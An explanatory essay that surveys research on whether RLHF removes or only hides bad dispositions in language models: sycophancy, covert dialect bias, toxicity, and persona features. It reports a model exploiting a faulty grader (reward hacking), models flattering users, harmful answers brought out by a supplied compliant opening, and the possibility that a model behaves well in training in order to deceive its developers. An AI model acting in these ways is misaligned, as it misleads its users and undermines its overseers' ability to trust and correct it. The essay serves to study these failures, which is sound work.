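With persona training alone, the model mentioned goblins almost only when using the persona. In a model that already mentioned goblins in ordinary conversation, the same training raised mentions under other prompts by about 22 percentage points. This fits a loop, since creature words in general fine-tuning data could have made it easier for the Nerdy reward to spread them further. But these models learned from examples rather than a reward, so the experiment shows only that OpenAI's explanation is plausible.

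### A procedure for finding the source

The goblin investigation suggests a procedure for tracing other faults. The table lists the steps and shows how OpenAI could have applied them to GPT-4o's flattery.

| Step | What it can establish | A version for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the behaviour clusters | Which settings and prompts to examine | Compare replies with memory on and off, and across kinds of request |
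| Compare rewards for matched answers | Which reward favours the behaviour | Score flattering and plain versions of the same answer with each reward |
| Track the behaviour over training | When it appears and whether it spreads | Test every saved checkpoint for sycophancy |
| Remove the suspected signal and retrain | Whether the signal caused the behaviour | Repeat the update without the thumbs reward |

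For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported only part of the first step. It had seen user memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A developer who tests only the finished model can easily blame the wrong training stage. Yang and colleagues measured how often the open model SmolLM3 sided with users' stated opinions. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate from 71.4 per cent in the base model to 91.8 per cent, and preference training left it unchanged, so changing the preference data would have been a poor first step.

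Finding the responsible data is harder for flattery than for goblins, because no single word identifies it. Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's activations that separated agreement with the user from disagreement. They checked that pushing the activations along this direction made the model more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. They caution that a high score does not prove that a dataset caused the behaviour, but developers can use the scores to choose which data to remove in a test.

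The final step is the most convincing and usually the most expensive. It works best when the developer changes one thing at a time. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later fall in goblin mentions would not show which change contributed most. Retiring the personality alone could have cut mentions by about two thirds without changing the model's parameters, if its former users got ordinary responses. OpenAI has not reported how often a model trained without the reward mentions goblins.

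### Removing a reward or forbidding the behaviour

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company removed the reward too late for that model. When employees noticed that it kept mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction not to mention them. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, also bans mentions of raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

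An instruction like this works at once and takes almost no effort, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creature references back. An instruction also has no effect in products that do not include it.

Zhao and colleagues found that instructions may only partly suppress a trained behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. Adding a system prompt telling it to refuse reduced the acceptance rate to 26.2 per cent, compared with zero before the fine-tuning.

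Another experiment used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and it ran without an error. The trained model exploited this in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and not to resort to reward hacking.

Removing a reward stops future training from strengthening the habit but doesn't change a model that has already learned it. That model's answers may also carry the habit into its successors' training data, so the developer has to filter the data as well. Removal can also discard useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means an answer went wrong, so giving the thumbs reward less weight may be better than dropping it.

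Developers may want to confine a behaviour to the setting where it is welcome, such as a playful personality. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a KL penalty on the model's answers when it had no special prompt, which kept its default behaviour close to the original. They tested the penalty on a model that had learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0 to 61.0 per cent.

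In the programming experiment, a similar penalty reduced exploitation of the grader to 0.2 per cent or less under every reported prompt, including the one used in training, and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the exploit but lost much of that improvement. The reinforcement learning results come from a single small model, so they do not show whether the method would work at the scale of GPT-5.5.

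## The argument that RLHF treats symptoms and not causes

OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins suppressed a habit that remained in the model's parameters. Critics make a similar charge against RLHF itself, that it stops a model from showing bad behaviour without removing whatever produces it. Their argument has two premises:

1. RLHF scores a model's answers, not the internal process that produces them.
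2. Different internal processes can produce the same answers to the training prompts.

Therefore, training on the scores can remove a bad behaviour from those answers and leave its source in place.

The first premise is true of standard RLHF, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. Papadatos and Freedman computed a sycophancy score from the reward model's activations and subtracted it from the reward, but this method also took no account of how the language model arrived at its answers.

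The second premise is also sound. Suppose one model answers questions by working out what is true, and another by guessing what the rater believes. If raters are right about 95 of 100 training questions, both models give the same answers to those 95. The second model scores higher on the other five, so the worse process earns more reward overall.

But the conclusion describes only what can happen. Whether it does happen depends on which parts of the model training changes.

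### What a weight update changes

RLHF changes the model's parameters rather than filtering its finished answers. When an answer scores badly, the training algorithm estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect that answer's probability, and adjusts each parameter roughly in proportion to its effect. The update therefore reaches the parameters that produced the answer, which is a good reason to doubt that the change is superficial.

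A disposition can still survive such updates. In a much simplified model, the strength of flattery is a × b, where a is the strength of an internal disposition to flatter and b is the strength of the link from that disposition to the answer. If flattery lowers the reward, each small training step reduces a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. The product falls to zero while a² − b² stays constant, so if a starts out larger than b, the link disappears but part of the disposition remains.

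| Starting point | Flattery before | After training | Flattery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong disposition, weak link (a = 4, b = 1) | 4 | a = 3.87, b = 0 | 0 |
| Weak disposition, strong link (a = 1, b = 4) | 4 | a = 0, b = 3.87 | 0 |

Both models have stopped flattering people on the training prompts. Suppose an unusual prompt connects the disposition to the answer through a link of strength 1 that training never used. The first model flatters at a strength of 3.87, almost as much as before training, because the reward hardly changed its disposition. The second doesn't flatter at all, because the same reward removed the disposition.

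In real models, the changes that matter can occur away from the output. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. In a task with negated statements, the probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training fixed this.

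Laubrock had copies of two models from each stage of training and traced the change in their authorship judgements to weights in the early layers. Post-training had therefore altered how the models used information they already had. The change happened during supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, and it concerned judgements about texts, so it doesn't show what RLHF does to a harmful disposition.

### Three things people call the cause

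When a chatbot tells a user that a mistaken belief is correct, critics may have any of three causes in mind, each of which needs a different treatment and test. The base model may have learned to flatter from web text in which people flatter one another. Raters may have preferred the flattering answer because they shared the mistake or liked the tone. Or the trained model may have learned to follow a rule such as "say what the reader wants to hear".

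| Possible cause | What treating it would mean | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition the base model took from its data | Weakening the disposition itself, or preventing it from forming | The behaviour stays rare on prompts unlike those used in training |
| Errors in the human judgements | Giving judges the knowledge, time or tools to notice what they missed | Verified accuracy rises along with approval, including on questions that judges used to get wrong |
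| The aim or rule that the trained model follows | Training on cases in which the intended rule and its rivals give different answers | The model follows the intended rule in new cases where a rival rule would earn more reward |

RLHF can weaken a base model's habits, but the KL penalty preserves bad habits as well as useful ones such as grammar. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe KL-penalised training as a form of Bayesian inference. The base model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward model supplies the evidence, so a habit persists unless the reward counts against it. They still think better methods could solve the problem of inherited bias, and suggest using human feedback to filter or annotate the pretraining data.

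Errors in the judgements are different, because RLHF itself creates the problem. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand trained on feedback from people who saw it only in flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because they couldn't tell the difference. A view from another angle would have exposed the mistake, but many tasks have no such simple remedy. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

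A model may learn the wrong rule even from perfect judgements. Laubrock added 2,000 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI, to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at telling the two apart in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but in chat it tended to take human messages for AI ones and vice versa. Laubrock used supervised fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can fail in the same way whenever the intended goal is correlated with something else in training.

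Treating one cause can make another harder to see. If raters were right about all 100 questions in the earlier example, the guesser would lose its advantage. But the two models would then give identical answers and so receive identical scores. The guesser's fault would appear only later, with a user who held a false belief that the raters didn't share.

### Limits of the method and of the goal

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better versions of RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. They class ten of the 23 problems they list as fundamental, including people's inability to judge difficult work, how easily a model can mislead them, and the chance that a policy learns the wrong goal from correct rewards. They class bias inherited from the base model as tractable, so a critic who thinks the base model is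 the untreated cause is pointing to a problem that, in their view, better versions of RLHF could address.

They admit that the boundary between the two categories is soft, and their conclusion is milder than the claim that RLHF treats symptoms and not causes. They write that RLHF seems to improve average behaviour, but that its effect on the worst behaviour is unclear, and jailbreaks show that models can still give harmful answers. They recommend using it as one of several safety measures that fail in different ways. They also urge special caution because RLHF optimises for approval, which tends to make its failures hard for people to notice.

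In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) look for causes outside the model. They examine the common goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd-workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and in later work on constitutional AI they asked a model which of two answers was less harmful. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that choosing the less harmful answer tolerates some harm and does nothing to find its causes.

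This objection is weak as an account of training, because a comparison between two bad answers can still teach a model which way to improve, and repeated rounds can make its answers much better than either. It is stronger as an objection to the goal, because an answer can help one person and hurt another, and comparing two texts does not settle whose interests should count. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also cite evidence that data workers adjust their ratings to the values they expect their mostly Western employers to hold. If so, the judgements used to train a model may already contain something like sycophancy.

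They conclude that value alignment cannot be achieved by technical means alone, and call for limits on how people use current models, public deliberation about safety requirements, and smaller models built for specific purposes. Their conclusion would be a reason for caution even if RLHF treated every internal cause of bad behavior, because a model could have exactly the dispositions its developers wanted and still harm people the developers never consulted.

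When critics on AI safety forums talk about causes, they usually mean something inside the model. One of their arguments is that a badly behaved agent survives beneath the polite one, because anyone with the weights can easily fine-tune a model to behave badly again. But this doesn't show that the disposition survived. In the simplified example above, an update of the same size restores flattery in both models, including the one whose disposition to flatter had fallen to zero. The ease of reversal shows that good behaviour is fragile, which matters a great deal when developers publish a model's weights, but it doesn't show what the model will do if nobody retrains it.

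### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim that post-training is shallow comes from *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. They found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

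This is a claim about where abilities come from, and it doesn't by itself imply that bad dispositions survive training. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* links the two. A base model has learned from honest and dishonest writers, so it gives some probability to continuing a text as either. Suppose it starts with odds of nine to one that the writer is honest, and the dishonest writer behaves well until some trigger appears. If both writers were equally likely to produce each of the 1,000 good examples, the odds stay at nine to one. The post therefore argues that a small set of examples will probably fail. One reply is that Zhou and colleagues never promised to eliminate harmful answers, and the post concedes that "sufficiently" might mean behaving safely only 80 per cent of the time.

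The post exempts RLHF from this argument because a model trained on rewards no longer simply predicts text. That exemption looks too broad. If Casper and colleagues are right that KL-penalised training resembles Bayesian inference, two writers who give the same answers earn the same reward, so their relative odds again stay the same. But RLHF has one advantage over a fixed set of examples because it trains on the model's own answers. If the dishonest writer slips during training, the reward can count against it.

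The strongest objection to the hypothesis is that more post-training keeps improving models. Lambert called the hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, March 2025). He argued that a few thousand examples can transform a model's style and its scores on chat tests, but that the gains don't always carry over to harder skills. He cited research by Raghavendra and colleagues showing that post-training can teach new skills, and a maths dataset on which performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples.

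Yet Lambert accepts much of the picture behind the hypothesis. He thinks that post-training mostly draws out and amplifies useful behaviour already latent in the base model. His team raised the average score of one model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining. He rejects the idea that a change is unimportant just because its ingredients were already present.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the dispute is about. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance. The hypothesis is then that many complex tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights, so researchers can compare all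 three on one scale.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. This supports the hypothesis, but the objection about further gains still holds, because the answer depends on the level of performance required. With a program of about 150 kilobytes, the same model reached 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The researchers suggest that going further may take far more information.

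Post-training makes good performance much easier to reach. Before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach the best GSM8K score the researchers could get from it. Afterwards, it scored higher, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Some of this improvement may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems. The program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

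These results concern maths, translation and following instructions, not safety, but they show that a small change to a model can matter a lot. If half a kilobyte can more than double a model's maths score, an equally small change might make a model much safer or much more dangerous. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the same measure could show how easily people can draw unsafe abilities out of a published model. It would not show whether the model tends to use those abilities.

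### RLHF as a first step

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper that tested RLHF on robots and Atari games, defends the method without claiming that it addresses every cause. Casper and colleagues report that in 2023 he called it a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems. He had expected simple versions to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of what a model does, and because a model might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct.

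His case for working on RLHF anyway is partly practical. Before 2017, many researchers thought training on expensive human judgements would never be efficient enough to use, so they had little interest in its deeper faults. More ambitious proposals also need the same techniques. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge, and the developer still has to turn that person's expensive verdicts into a reward.

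Christiano has also answered the objection that RLHF hides problems and so keeps people from studying them. He argues that researchers can still train models without it. They can also train a model with a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one, as Wen and colleagues later did when they showed that RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing. RLHF thus gives researchers realistic failures to study. He also does not expect that developers without RLHF would look for deeper remedies, since they would probably patch the same faults in other ways.

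The critics' best reply is that this check requires a stronger judge. Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers, but developers often use RLHF because no such answers exist. In those cases, researchers may miss the same faults as the raters. RLHF can also be mistaken for a full solution when it is only a first step. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues complain that AI companies often present it as ensuring that their products conform to human values, which is far more than Christiano claims.

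### Whether better answers are "just style"

Lambert responds to the charge that RLHF changes only style by arguing that presentation is part of an answer's value, since a clear explanation can help where a muddled one with the same facts does not. He prints answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The first version had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and the second had also trained on preferences. He says the information is similar, but the second answer is longer and has more structure and formatting.

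That pair of answers helps the critics as much as it helps Lambert. Tülu 3's gains in maths and coding are better evidence for his view, because a change of tone can't explain them. He also acknowledges drawbacks. Alibaba's developers reported that DPO raised human preference ratings for early Qwen models but lowered their benchmark scores. In April 2025, Meta advertised that an experimental version of Llama 4 had placed second on Chatbot Arena. That version gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the released version later ranked far lower. Lambert concludes that such failures of style gave RLHF its bad reputation, but that careful developers now use the same tools well.

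Lambert also argues that the algorithm is not to blame for developers' choices. Llama 2 Chat once refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, because it treated the process as a living thing. Lambert attributes this to an overly cautious period in development. Developers had rewarded caution and the model had learned it, so the remedy was to change what they rewarded.

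None of this shows that RLHF removes bad dispositions. A model can become better at maths and still tell people what they want to hear. Critics can also draw on Lambert's own account of post-training. If training mostly amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model, other latent behaviour may remain. A defender can reply that latent behaviour does no harm unless something brings it out, and that critics need to show how often this happens in use.

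The most serious version of the worry is that a model will behave well in training in order to deceive its developers. Christiano called the likelihood of this, once developers take simple countermeasures, a completely open empirical question. He thought the existing arguments made such deception plausible but couldn't justify putting the probability at 90 per cent rather than 50.

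## Checking what the training changed and what it left in place

If RLHF only covers up a disposition that the base model learned from its data, the disposition should reappear in tests that the training did not prepare the model for. Researchers have looked for it in answers to indirect questions, token probabilities and the network's activations. They can find a retained tendency, meaning that the behaviour turns up in ordinary use, or only a retained capacity, meaning that some prompt or intervention can bring it out.

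### Open and hidden racial bias

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. It used tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. If "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after the first tweet and 1 per cent after the second, its association with African American English is ln 2, or 0.69.

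They called a bias covert if it appeared in this test and overt if it appeared when the prompt named African Americans. To see what human feedback had changed, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group or its dialect.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
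| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The journal article prints the first figure without its minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, includes it, and the reported test statistic fits the negative value better.)

GPT-3.5's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "passionate" when the prompt mentioned race, but "lazy" and "aggressive" when the only cue was African American English. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback hides racism on the surface and leaves deeper stereotypes in place. Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. Across all the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 per cent when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English.

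The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 uses nine prompts per model. The published means and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 in covert favourability to a rise of about 0.55. They rule out a covert rise as large as the overt rise of 1.27, but not a moderate one. GPT-3.5 had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

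No one had trained the model to treat the two dialects alike, either. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach this. Under the formula for the best policy, training changes a feature of the answers only if the feature is correlated with exponentiated reward, so an association unrelated to the reward should remain. The reward may even make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American language and were 4 per cent less accurate on them on average.

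In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves, which avoided the problem of comparing two finished products. They applied DPO and two other preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The base model associated both the most and the least favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. That pattern remained after all three methods, while the overt associations changed more. In a 2024 abstract for the paper, they concluded that training mostly worsened the biases or left them relatively unchanged. The full paper describes the changes as marginal.

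This is weak evidence that covert bias resists RLHF in general. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), and they acknowledge that their preference data was not designed to correct dialect bias. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more post-training, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it now associated nearly every trait more strongly with standard English. Extensive post-training had apparently changed the covert associations, replacing one skew with another.

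### Retests on newer models

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) repeated the dialect test on ten open-weight models, asking about prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were roughly 17 per cent more probable after African American English than after standard English. All ten models showed the bias for roommates, and nine showed it for neighbours.

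These effects are small. To find out how large a difference would arise by accident, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect with trivial facts, such as whether a person liked red or blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger. Some opposites also became more probable together, such as "dirty" and "clean" for African American English. This dialect was harder for the models to predict than any other in the study, so some of the effect may come from unfamiliarity. Hofmann and colleagues had used Appalachian English and deliberately noisy text to test a related explanation, a general bias against non-standard writing, and found that it could not account for their results. The ten newer models include both base and instruction-tuned ones, so their average shows that the bias persists but does not show how tuning affected it.

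Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini) to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the African American English versions of the tweets worse, and the gap generally grew when they were given both versions at once, as they might be when ranking job applicants. The gap did not consistently grow in other Llama models.

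Naming the dialect made the bias even worse, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that models show less bias when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid insulting named racial groups without extending that training to named dialects.

Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. Training that directly targets covert bias can therefore reduce it, at least on the kind of test used in training.

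Post-training can also make an implicit bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) describes a test in which a model assigns the words "black" and "white" to positive and negative words. An unbiased model would assign "black" to the negative words half the time. The base model did so 64.1 per cent of the time and the aligned model 91.4 per cent, although alignment had reduced explicit bias. The aligned model seemed to interpret the two words as colours rather than races. When the prompts included racial names, the figure was 38.5 per cent. Some of the increase may therefore reflect what people write about the colour black rather than an older racial prejudice, since the training had changed how the model interpreted the question.

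Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested more recent systems, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on stereotypes about caste, race and seven other categories. On prompts about race that asked them to fill a blank with a group, the models refused 13.6 per cent of the time when the description was negative and 3.4 per cent when it was positive. When models agreed to choose between groups for a job or a resource, they picked the stereotypical option 98 per cent of the time. But when asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the counter-stereotypical answer. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether alignment redirected an existing bias, as its title claims.

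### Where the token probabilities differ

Indirect questions sample a model's behaviour a few prompts at a time. Researchers who have both the base model and the tuned one can make a closer comparison by giving both the same text and measuring how their next-token probabilities differ.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). At each position in a tuned model's answer, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. At most positions, the base model also ranked that token first. The tokens that differed were mainly stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers, and these differences became less common as the answer went on.

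In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at each token of harmful answers to harmful requests. The divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model continued it much as the base model would have. They also found that a base model became far less likely to give a harmful answer if they started its answer with the opening words of a refusal.

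A change confined to the opening of an answer can transform the whole answer. Suppose, in this invented example, that a base model opens with a refusal 10 per cent of the time and a tuned model does so 99 per cent of the time, but the two behave identically after that. In both models, answers that open with a refusal turn harmful 2 per cent of the time, and all other answers turn harmful 95 per cent of the time.

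| Situation | Base model, harmful answers | Tuned model, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses its own opening | 85.7% | 2.9% |
| User supplies a compliant opening | 95% | 95% |

The KL divergence is 2.2 nats at the opening and zero everywhere else. Tuning removed nearly all the harm as measured in the first row, but hardly changed the model as measured in the second. The second row shows that the model retained a capacity, and how much this matters depends on whether users can supply the opening.

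For the same reason, a low proportion of changed tokens is poor evidence that tuning was superficial. The base model in Lin's comparison had already received the beginning of the tuned model's answer. It might never have written that beginning itself, and every later token depends on it. If 5 per cent of the tokens in a 200-token answer differ, there are ten points where the base model might have gone on to write a different answer.

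These measurements come mostly from chat models released in 2023 and 2024, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. They do not establish that the changes in current frontier models are equally shallow. They also cover only outputs, so they do not show what happened to the mechanisms that produced harmful continuations in the base model.

### A toxic component that stayed in place

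In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that readily produces toxic text. They first trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's activations, which gave them a direction that represents toxicity. They then looked for individual components, called value vectors, that point in the same direction.

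A value vector is a fixed list of numbers that part of the network can add to its running activations. A second list, the key vector, determines which inputs trigger this addition and how much is added. Lee and colleagues checked which tokens the suspicious value vectors made more probable and found insults and obscenities.

Lee and colleagues used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones, and it became much less toxic. Yet the toxic value vectors had barely changed. Many small changes elsewhere had shifted the activations that reached the components containing these vectors, so the components switched on less often. When the researchers enlarged a few of the key vectors to make the components switch on more easily, the toxicity came back.

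Suppose a simplified component adds its toxic vector in proportion to its input, and adds nothing if the input is negative. Before training, a provocative prompt produces an input of 1.5. Training lowers every input by 2, so the same prompt now produces −0.5 and the component adds nothing. An unusual prompt that would have produced 5 now produces 3, so the component still adds the toxic vector. Similarly, in the earlier example, training removed the link between flattery and the answer but left most of the disposition.

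The experiment is good evidence that preference training can bypass a harmful component without erasing it. It is weaker evidence of how often that component activates in ordinary use, because the researchers restored the toxicity by editing the network rather than by finding natural prompts that triggered it. A later analysis, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the bypass explains only part of the improvement. Reduced activity in toxic components accounted for less than half of it, and much of the rest came from small shifts in many other components, so a search for one surviving component can miss most of what the training did.

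### Weaknesses that the base model barely had

The base model in the toxicity experiment already behaved badly before tuning, but sycophancy may begin during tuning. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer or a fake earlier reply in which the assistant had already chosen it. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but followed the cue when it was present.

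| Family | Flips, base model | Flips, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Tuning seems to have created most of the weakness in four model families. The exception is Qwen, whose developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this might explain the difference, but they could not test it.

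The contrast is probably less extreme than the counts make it look. A model can flip only on a question it first gets right, so a base model that does worse at multiple choice has fewer chances to flip. A base model may also ignore a user's suggestion because it has not learned to treat the text as a conversation. But the SmolLM3 base model that Yang and colleagues tested already sided with users' stated opinions most of the time. Base models seem to vary widely, and testing whether a model agrees with an opinion is different from testing whether it abandons a correct answer.

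For each cue, Gupta and colleagues then found a direction that separated a tuned model's activations when it flipped from those when it resisted. They computed it as the difference between the average activations in the two cases, the same method Fein and colleagues used for hedging. The direction predicted flips on held-out datasets, with an average AUC between 0.69 and 0.82 depending on the model.

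Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so Gupta and colleagues gave them the same prompts and tested whether the base models' activations could separate the questions on which the tuned model had flipped from those on which it had resisted. They repeated the test without the cue because some questions might be harder than others. In the four families with few base-model flips, adding the cue improved the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The tuned models' directions outperformed random ones by 0.20 to 0.31, and the researchers conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three to five times.

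That ratio compares unlike quantities, since one figure subtracts the score without the cue and the other subtracts the score of a random direction. If both are measured against chance (0.5), the result depends on the cue. For a suggested answer, the average AUC was 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the tuned ones, so much of the signal was there before tuning. The base models apparently had some representation of being told an answer, even though they rarely acted on it. For the other five cues in the comparison, the average AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.73.

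A direction that predicts a behaviour may not cause it. To test whether this one did, the researchers subtracted it from the tuned models' activations as they answered, using a strength that left at least 90 per cent of correct answers correct. This corrected 7 to 20 per cent of the answers that the cue had made wrong, while subtracting a random direction corrected under 5 per cent. The direction is therefore one of the causes, but subtracting it left most of the errors in place.

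The study compares finished models, so it does not show which stage of training caused the weakness. But it weakens the assumption that post-training hides faults a base model already had. For these models, cleaning up the pretraining data while keeping the same post-training might leave nearly the same weakness.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Some researchers say that a base model learns many characters from its training text and that post-training makes one of them the default. On this view, a disposition belongs to a character, and a model may still be able to play a character it hardly ever plays.

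Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice in a single subject, and the model began to behave badly on unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to describe differences between answers, to find which internal features had become more active. One of these features responded most strongly in pretraining text to the words of morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity in the original model produced bad behaviour, and reducing it in the fine-tuned model suppressed some of it.

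The feature's links to pretraining text suggest that ordinary post-training had left it available. Fine-tuning on a small amount of bad data brought it out, and a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour. These results show that a little training can have broad effects, but they don't imply that GPT-4o was playing the dubious character before it was fine-tuned on the bad data.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), mapped the characters of three open models. They prompted each model to play hundreds of roles, recorded its activations and looked for the main ways these activations differed between roles. The leading direction ran from roles close to the usual helpful assistant to fantastical roles and others unlike an assistant. Base models had a similar direction, and pushing their activations towards the assistant end produced helpful human types such as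 consultants and coaches. Post-training therefore built its assistant partly from material already in the base model.

Conversations with emotionally distressed users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the tuned models away from that end, and the models were then more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers reduced such answers by preventing the activations from moving too far along the direction. This comes closer than the toxicity experiment to showing a retained tendency, because conversation alone caused the drift, without any edits to the network. But a single direction cannot capture everything that post-training changed, and a model can stay close to its usual assistant character and still flatter the user if flattery is part of that character.

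*The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines the one users meet. This would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. Training on insecure code, for example, would give the model evidence about what kind of character writes such code, and the model would generalise from that character. The paper leaves open how complete this account is, including whether a tuned model has any aims apart from those of the character it plays. If RLHF selects a character, it can change a model's behaviour across many situations, including some that no rater ever saw, but a prompt or later training could still bring out the rejected characters.

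## Checking whether good behaviour holds outside the training tasks

A model can behave well on every training task and still have learned the wrong rule, like the earlier model that guessed what raters believed instead of working out what was true. More generally, it may have learned to satisfy its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers, such as a reward model, software tests or another language model. To find out, researchers have to test the model in situations where satisfying the grader and following the intended rule lead to different behaviour.

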